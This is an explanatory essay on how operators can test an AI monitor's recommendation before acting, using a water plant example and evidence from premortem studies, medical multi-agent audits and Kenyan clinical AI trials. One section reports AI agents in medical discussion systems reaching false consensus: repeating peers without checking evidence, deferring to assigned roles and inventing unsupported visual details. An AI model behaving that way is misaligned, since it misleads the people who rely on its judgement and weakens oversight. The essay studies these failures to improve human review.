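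Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, distinguish a doctor's regret at withholding a needed treatment from her regret at giving a harmful one. In their model, a doctor who decides entirely by these feelings gains nothing from a test because she ignores the probability of disease. An operator who mainly fears blame for a missed attack may likewise isolate the system regardless of what the engineer finds.

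The operators can also choose a reversible step, such as blocking the laptop for an hour, which gives them time to learn more. Holding can be irreversible, because nobody can undo the damage an intruder does in the meantime.

Serious harm to people needs different treatment, because putting a dollar price on each injury would allow a large enough saving to justify hurting someone. Engineers of critical systems often set a limit instead. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of civil aircraft, in which no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. It cites the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a case where the developers had not dealt with the hazard of one faulty sensor.

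The water plant could rule out any action that leaves the hospital without water or restarts a pump while someone is working on it, and then compare the costs of the remaining options. But every option carries some risk to people, even having the engineer drive to the pump at night, so a limit of zero would rule out everything. The plant therefore has to set a small probability of serious harm as its limit, which still involves weighing safety against other things. If every option exceeds the limit, the operators should choose the one least likely to cause serious harm.

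### What different checks can reveal

*Before Agents Decide* (2026) borrows a distinction from the psychologists Kirsh and Maglio between actions that improve someone's information and actions that directly advance the task. Turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see its hidden side doesn't bring it closer to being solved, but it makes the next move easier to judge. Similarly, a plant has several ways to get more information before it isolates a controller.

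| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor | The pump never changed speed | Who changed it, if it did |
| Site inspection | A contractor at work, a missing hand switch, the wrong address on the controller | Altered software |
| Dry run | The commands would disconnect the wrong device | How the pump responds |
| Test system | The controller's program stops when it loses the network | Differences between the test equipment and the real pump |
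| Small first stage | How the real pump, pipes and staff cope | Problems that take longer to appear than the stage lasts |

In a dry run, the operators go through every step without carrying it out. Some software can list the changes it would make. If the list includes the standby pump, the operators have caught the error before the software changes anything. A dry run on paper also helps, because an operator who reads out "now switch the pump to local control" may discover that nobody on duty has the key.

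A test system goes further and carries out the action on equipment nobody depends on. At the water plant, that might be a spare controller driving a small motor. The test becomes less reliable the more this equipment differs from the live equipment. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect behind its email outage partly because they ran on less powerful hardware.

The small first stage matters most when a recommendation covers many devices. Suppose the monitor recommends isolating all 20 of the plant's pump controllers from the network, and 4 of the pumps cannot run without it. If the operators start with one pump chosen at random, they have a 20% chance of finding the problem. With five, the chance rises to 72%, but more pumps may stop. It is better to pick pumps deliberately, such as one old and one new, because they will probably differ more than two of the same model.

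Before starting, the operators should agree on a stop rule. For example, they might reconnect the first controller if street pressure stays below a set level for two minutes, or if the display stops showing the tank's level. The rule should name someone who can order the stop without asking permission. Without one, staff who are keen to finish may explain away each warning sign.

If the intruder is real, working in stages gives it more time. At half an hour per controller, the last of the 20 would stay connected for nine and a half hours. The town must also be able to survive the first stage. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept some learning by doing for new technologies when some failures are tolerable, but not when the harm would be irreversible or otherwise have serious consequences for society.

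### Combining two or three sources

Suppose the operators have three tests available after an alert, each of which misses 10% of compromised controllers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If the tests' errors are independent, the overall error rates depend on the rule for combining the results.

| Isolate if | Compromises missed | Sound controllers isolated | Expected loss per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
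| One test is positive (only one used) | 10% | 5% | $35,000 |
| Either of two is positive | 1% | 9.8% | $37,000 |
| Both of two are positive | 19% | 0.25% | $32,000 |
| At least two of three are positive | 2.8% | 0.7% | $7,000 |

With the either rule, the operators miss an intruder only if both tests do, which happens 1% of the time (10% × 10%). But they also isolate a sound controller whenever either test gives a false positive, which happens 9.8% of the time (1 − 0.95²). The both rule nearly eliminates needless isolations but misses almost one compromise in five. With two of three, the operators miss 2.8% of compromises, because exactly two tests miss 2.7% (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) and all three miss 0.1%.

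Following the majority of three tests improves on a single test in both respects, although the two extra tests are worth only about $28,000 together. The operators can get the same result for less money by running two tests and using the third only if those disagree, which would happen after about one alert in ten. When the first two agree, they already form a majority.

All these figures hold only if the tests are independent. Suppose all three read the pump's speed from its controller, and 5% of intruders send false readings that fool every test. Each test still misses 10% of compromises in total, but the two-of-three rule now misses 5.8% instead of 2.8%, and the either-of-two rule misses 5.3% instead of 1%. Even with a hundred such tests, the operators would miss at least 5%.

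Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying failure rates simplistic, because some situations are hard for every system and nobody has a feasible way to prove that failures are independent. They still think that using different kinds of components generally makes a system more reliable, but that it is hard to show by how much in a particular case.

The rule for combining sources can also fail. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 report, the car had cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software combined the sensor data poorly. It favoured one sensor and then another, so it kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to other object to bicycle, and never determined where she was heading.

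Nuclear plants add layers of protection so that they depend less on any such method. A control system runs the reactor, a limiting system intervenes if the reactor approaches unsafe conditions, and a simpler shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. Engineers make their strongest claims only for the shutdown system, which they can analyse thoroughly. A water plant could similarly let a float switch cut the power to a pump when the tank is nearly full, whatever the AI recommends.

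### False consensus among AI agents

Asking several AI agents for a joint answer may not give you independent opinions. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined systems in which AI agents play medical specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. Another AI audited the discussions in 14,400 runs across six such systems and six sets of medical questions, some with images.

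The audit found that in 98% of cases, agents repeated earlier views without going back to the evidence. In 17%, an agent relied on a fact or visual detail that the case did not support. In one of those cases, an agent chose the correct answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that description, and all of them settled on a wrong answer.

The audit also found that in 29% of cases the final answer followed an agent's assigned role instead of the evidence. In a question about a pelvic scan, two specialists kept their answer, but the system adopted the answer of the agent labelled as the radiologist. In 5% of cases a wrong majority overrode a correct minority. Even when all the agents agreed, their reasons were sometimes incompatible. Three gave the same answer to a cancer question while applying contradictory rules for judging how far the disease had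 spread.

More discussion did not generally solve these problems. The share of summaries that deferred to a role rose from 35% in the first round to 69% in the third, perhaps partly because mainly hard cases went to a third round. The groups were more accurate than a single model in some settings and less accurate in others.

Medical experts reviewed 400 of the auditing AI's judgements. They rejected 48 of the 200 that reported a failure, or 24%, but found only 6 missed failures among the other 200. The rates for rarer problems, such as the 5% for overruled minorities, are therefore rough. Repeating a view is also harmless if the view is correct, and the questions came from test collections, not patients. The audit is still good evidence that agents often agree without examining the case separately.

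At the water plant, a second AI should therefore receive the original readings without the monitor's report, and the operators should save its answer before it sees anyone else's. This prevents it from copying the monitor's conclusion, but both systems may still misread the data in the same way. An engineer taking new readings with a portable tester would add more than another AI working from the same data.

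## Whether asking "what if it is wrong?" improves decisions

The evidence on whether asking "what if it is wrong?" improves decisions is indirect. A direct test would give two groups of operators the same AI recommendations, some of them wrong, have only one group work through the four errors before acting, and compare the harm that followed. None of the studies below did this. Some tested related exercises, such as imagining that a plan has failed, and others measured what clinicians did when an AI questioned their decisions.

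### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed badly and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article. Each person writes down reasons alone, then everyone takes turns reading them out, which gives people who usually keep quiet a chance to speak. In one of Klein's examples, a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that a military planning program would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

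According to Collins in *The premortem*, people in a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Collins points out that Klein therefore overstated the result in writing that the exercise makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. A water-plant team that lists 13 ways for the isolation to go wrong instead of 10 benefits only if at least one of the extra three is realistic and worth checking.

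Later experiments mostly measured confidence. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Students in that group may have fixed real problems or just persuaded themselves that the plan was sound. Nobody carried the plan out, so we can't tell which level of confidence was right.

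Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students considering a university's plan for a possible security breach. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence than those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, group and individual premortems had about the same effect on confidence, though a study that small could easily miss a difference.

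A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff is more informative because it measured the quality of the answers. Working in teams of four to six, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so an expert panel could check which teams had anticipated what actually went wrong, without knowing which technique each had used. Collins reports that premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and were better at spotting the serious risks that people on the real project had missed. This is encouraging, but there were only about 17 to 25 teams, and premortems were compared with brainstorming rather than with a good checklist.

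Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports less encouraging results from three preregistered studies and a pilot. The 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal or solved anagrams. Imagining failure lowered their confidence, but it led them to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, more than their own skill or effort. It did not affect whether they acted to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing a prediction.

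Operators could fall into the same habit. If asked why the isolation failed, they might blame an unusually clever intruder, when it would be more useful to write that nobody phoned the contractor. A simple precaution is to require that every scenario include a check that someone on shift can carry out. Gandhi's participants were individuals thinking about their own performance, so a team reviewing a machine's recommendation might find it easier to be candid.

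Asking for too many reasons may backfire. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure before a real exam. Listing 12 thoughts about failure affected their judgements much as listing 3 about success did. Twelve are hard to think of, and people seem to take that difficulty as a sign that failure is unlikely. An operator struggling to complete a long form might similarly decide that the recommendation must be safe. This favours a short list like the four errors, although a finding about exams may not apply to pump controllers.

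### Considering the opposite, and deciding first

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested another way of questioning a conclusion. Their participants had strong views on the death penalty and read research supporting each side. People in this position tend to find flaws mainly in the research they disagree with. Asking them to be objective and unbiased did little to reduce this bias. It was weaker when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

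An operator can also ask whether they would have believed the monitor if it had reported, from the same data, that the controller was sound. The experiment also gives some support for warning staff about specific errors instead of telling them to be careful. Specific warnings may not work on an AI, though, as Kim and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 4.

Designers can also make software that has people pause before they accept a recommendation. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs, which they called cognitive forcing functions, on people choosing ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI gave suggestions, some of them wrong. Depending on the design, participants had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw each suggestion with an explanation straight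 away, but they still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that best reduced these errors, so staff might look for ways around such a feature.

These designs address a serious problem, since the clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues treated patients less accurately after seeing wrong predictions. At the water plant, an operator could look at the raw readings and write down what he would do before opening the recommendation. This takes a minute or two and gives the team a judgement the AI has not influenced.

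### An AI that questions clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes for mistakes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds none, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. This reverses the roles at the water plant, because here a person makes the plan and an AI checks it for mistakes.

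Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half the clinicians in each clinic, so 57 had it and 49 did not. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows results for March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

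| Kind of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Fewer errors per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 8.8 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7.2 |

These are useful gains in ordinary clinics, but OpenAI made the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and seven of the 18 authors work there. The physicians also judged written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect better note-taking rather than better care.

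Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and chance could easily explain the gap. Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients. The extra checking also lengthened the median visit, from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 with it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a larger test of patient outcomes at 16 Penda clinics. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were consistent with anything from 45% lower to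 8% higher.

Michigan Public (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The decrease appears only after the adjustment, though a reader could easily miss this. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic treated 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other.

The trial did confirm that the notes improved. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But clinicians with and without the tool were about equally likely to use antibiotics correctly for fever. Treatment failure is so rare in these clinics that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a difference, according to a co-author quoted by Michigan Public. Together, the two studies show that an AI's questions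 can improve clinicians' notes and probably some of their decisions, but not that patients get better as a result. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so a current one might help more.

### Whether reviewers find the same faults

Failure-scenario analysis is less useful if two teams find different problems in the same recommendation. The Kenyan research gives some idea of how often reviewers disagree. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits on a five-point scale, after training and with worked examples for each score. Their ratings were within one point of each other 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the category.

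The physicians agreed much less about whether the notes contained an error at all. Korom and colleagues measured this with kappa, a score on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The physicians scored between 0.22 and 0.29. A single reviewer's failure to find an error in a plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan is sound.

The language models GPT-4.1 and o3 rated the same notes and agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other. On errors in history-taking, for instance, kappa was 0.28 between GPT-4.1 and a physician and 0.26 between two physicians. However, both models' ratings generally showed larger benefits from AI Consult than the physicians' ratings did. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly, so ratings from a similar model could overstate the benefit.

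A plant can use disagreement between reviewers to estimate how much they have all missed. Suppose two teams separately list failure scenarios for the pump alert. The first finds 12 and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios, so it has probably found about half of all there are, which suggests a total of 20:

Estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

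The combined list contains 16 scenarios, so about 4 are still missing. If only 2 scenarios were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, and the teams should keep looking. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all scenarios are equally easy to find. Two teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things, which makes the estimate too low. This problem would be extreme with two lists from one AI, so it would be better to compare the AI's list with one from the technician who services the pump.

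### What it costs to doubt good advice

The main objection to routinely asking "what if it is wrong?" is that most advice may be good, so the question will mostly delay people in acting on good advice or lead them to reject it. The Kenyan trial shows how much good advice people can leave unused. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and how clinicians responded.

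| Experts' view of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They therefore did not fully follow at least 723 of the 918 sound alerts. The experts considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Ignoring good advice was a much more common problem in these clinics than following bad advice.

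The consequences can be severe. In the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. This happened in the first weeks, when alerts did not appear reliably, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. Penda's reviews found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

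We can use the same figures to estimate how many good alerts clinicians could wrongly reject before questioning did more harm than good. Suppose they questioned all 1,000 alerts and caught all 42 bad ones. If each mistake did equal harm, questioning would reduce harm only if they rejected fewer than 42 of the 918 good alerts, or 4.6%. If they caught only half of the bad ones, the limit would fall to 2.3%. But if following a bad alert did ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, clinicians who caught all the bad alerts could reject up to 46% of the good ones and still do better than by following every alert. The time spent on questioning would lower each of these limits.

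Whether doubt improves decisions therefore depends heavily on how harmful the bad advice is. It also depends on how well people distinguish good advice from bad, which the trial did not measure separately from other influences on a busy clinician. Nobody had asked these clinicians to consider how the advice could be wrong, so the trial doesn't show that such questions make people reject good advice. They may have rejected it because they were short of time or couldn't provide what the tool recommended.

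A team can guard against needless rejection by also asking, "What if the recommendation is right and we don't follow it?" In the case of the pump alert, an intruder would keep control of the pump. That gives the team a reason to finish its checks quickly and agree on a deadline for the decision.

### Matching the effort to the harm

Defenders of failure-scenario analysis can answer the objection by proposing to spend most of the effort on actions that are severe or hard to undo. Suppose the water plant's AI makes 1,000 recommendations a year, of which 20 could cause serious or irreversible harm. Spending half an hour on every recommendation would take 500 hours, while spending half an hour on each of those 20 and one minute on each of the others would take about 26 hours.

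| Recommended action | Questions before acting |
|---|---|
| Send someone to look at the pump | None, unless the trip leaves another urgent job undone |
| Block the laptop for an hour | Who might be using it? How do we unblock it? |
| Isolate the controller | All four errors, with an independent check |
| Wipe the controller | All four errors, an independent check, a tested backup and a second person's approval |

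Penda's experience gives this approach some support. In testing, the tool's designers found that setting the threshold too low produced so many alerts that clinicians might begin to ignore them, so they reserved the compulsory pop-up for cases where harm was likely or severe. The benefit also seemed larger in visits with a red alert, where clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer diagnostic errors, compared with 16% fewer across all visits, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap.

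The alert colours matched the physicians' ratings fairly well. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final alert about the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. The pattern was similar for history-taking and treatment, but the colours were almost unrelated to errors in choosing tests. Even when the final treatment alert was green, a third of the treatment plans contained an error.

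That is a good reason not to let the AI decide how much scrutiny its own recommendation gets. If it misjudges the situation, it may also mark a dangerous recommendation as routine. The plant should base the level of scrutiny on the action, because people can work out beforehand that wiping a controller is hard to undo, whatever fault the monitor reports.

There is little evidence for this rule. Korom and colleagues did not compare tiered alerts with uniform ones or measure whether decisions were reversible, and they found no clear relationship between the tool's benefit and how serious the patient's condition was. The rule rests mainly on comparing the harm a mistake would do with the effort of checking, which is sound if people can tell which actions are dangerous. They may misjudge this, for example by treating a restart as harmless when it erases the evidence of a fault.

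Penda's designers first considered checking the plan when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and felt uncomfortable going back on it, so the designers moved the check to the moment when the clinician finished each part of the notes. Operators should likewise ask what could go wrong before anyone tells the control room that the pump is coming offline, because the decision is harder to reverse once it has been announced.

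### When the exercise becomes a form

Requiring people to look at a warning does not ensure that they think about it. In the first month at Penda, visits ended with an unresolved red alert almost as often for clinicians with the tool as for those who could not see the alerts, about 35% to 40% in each group. This was partly because the software was slow and alerts could arrive too late. Penda made it faster, had respected colleagues explain its strengths and limits, coached individuals, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

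Even then, the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end. Ranking people on such a measure is also risky, because a clinician can sometimes clear an alert by rewording the notes without changing the treatment. Similarly, if a plant rewards staff for completing failure-scenario forms, they will probably complete the forms but may not test the AI's recommendations any more carefully.

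Some signs that the reviews are not working are easy to spot, such as the same sentences appearing on the form for every alert, scenarios that include no check, or a time at the top of the form that is later than the time of the action. The clearest sign is that the exercise never changes what anyone does. If 4% of recommendations were unsafe, roughly the share among Penda's red alerts, and reviewers caught all of them, the chance of 100 reviews in a row changing nothing would be only 2%. If reviewers caught half, the chance would be 13%. A long run without changes therefore means either that the recommendations are unusually good or that the reviews are not working.

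The supervisor can use a drill to test whether the reviewers are analyzing recommendations or only filling in the form. She could give them a recommendation based on the outdated network map, which confuses the north and south pumps. If they fill in all four scenarios and approve the isolation without anyone reading the address on the controller, they are only filling in the form. She could also include an entirely sound recommendation to see whether they still approve it.
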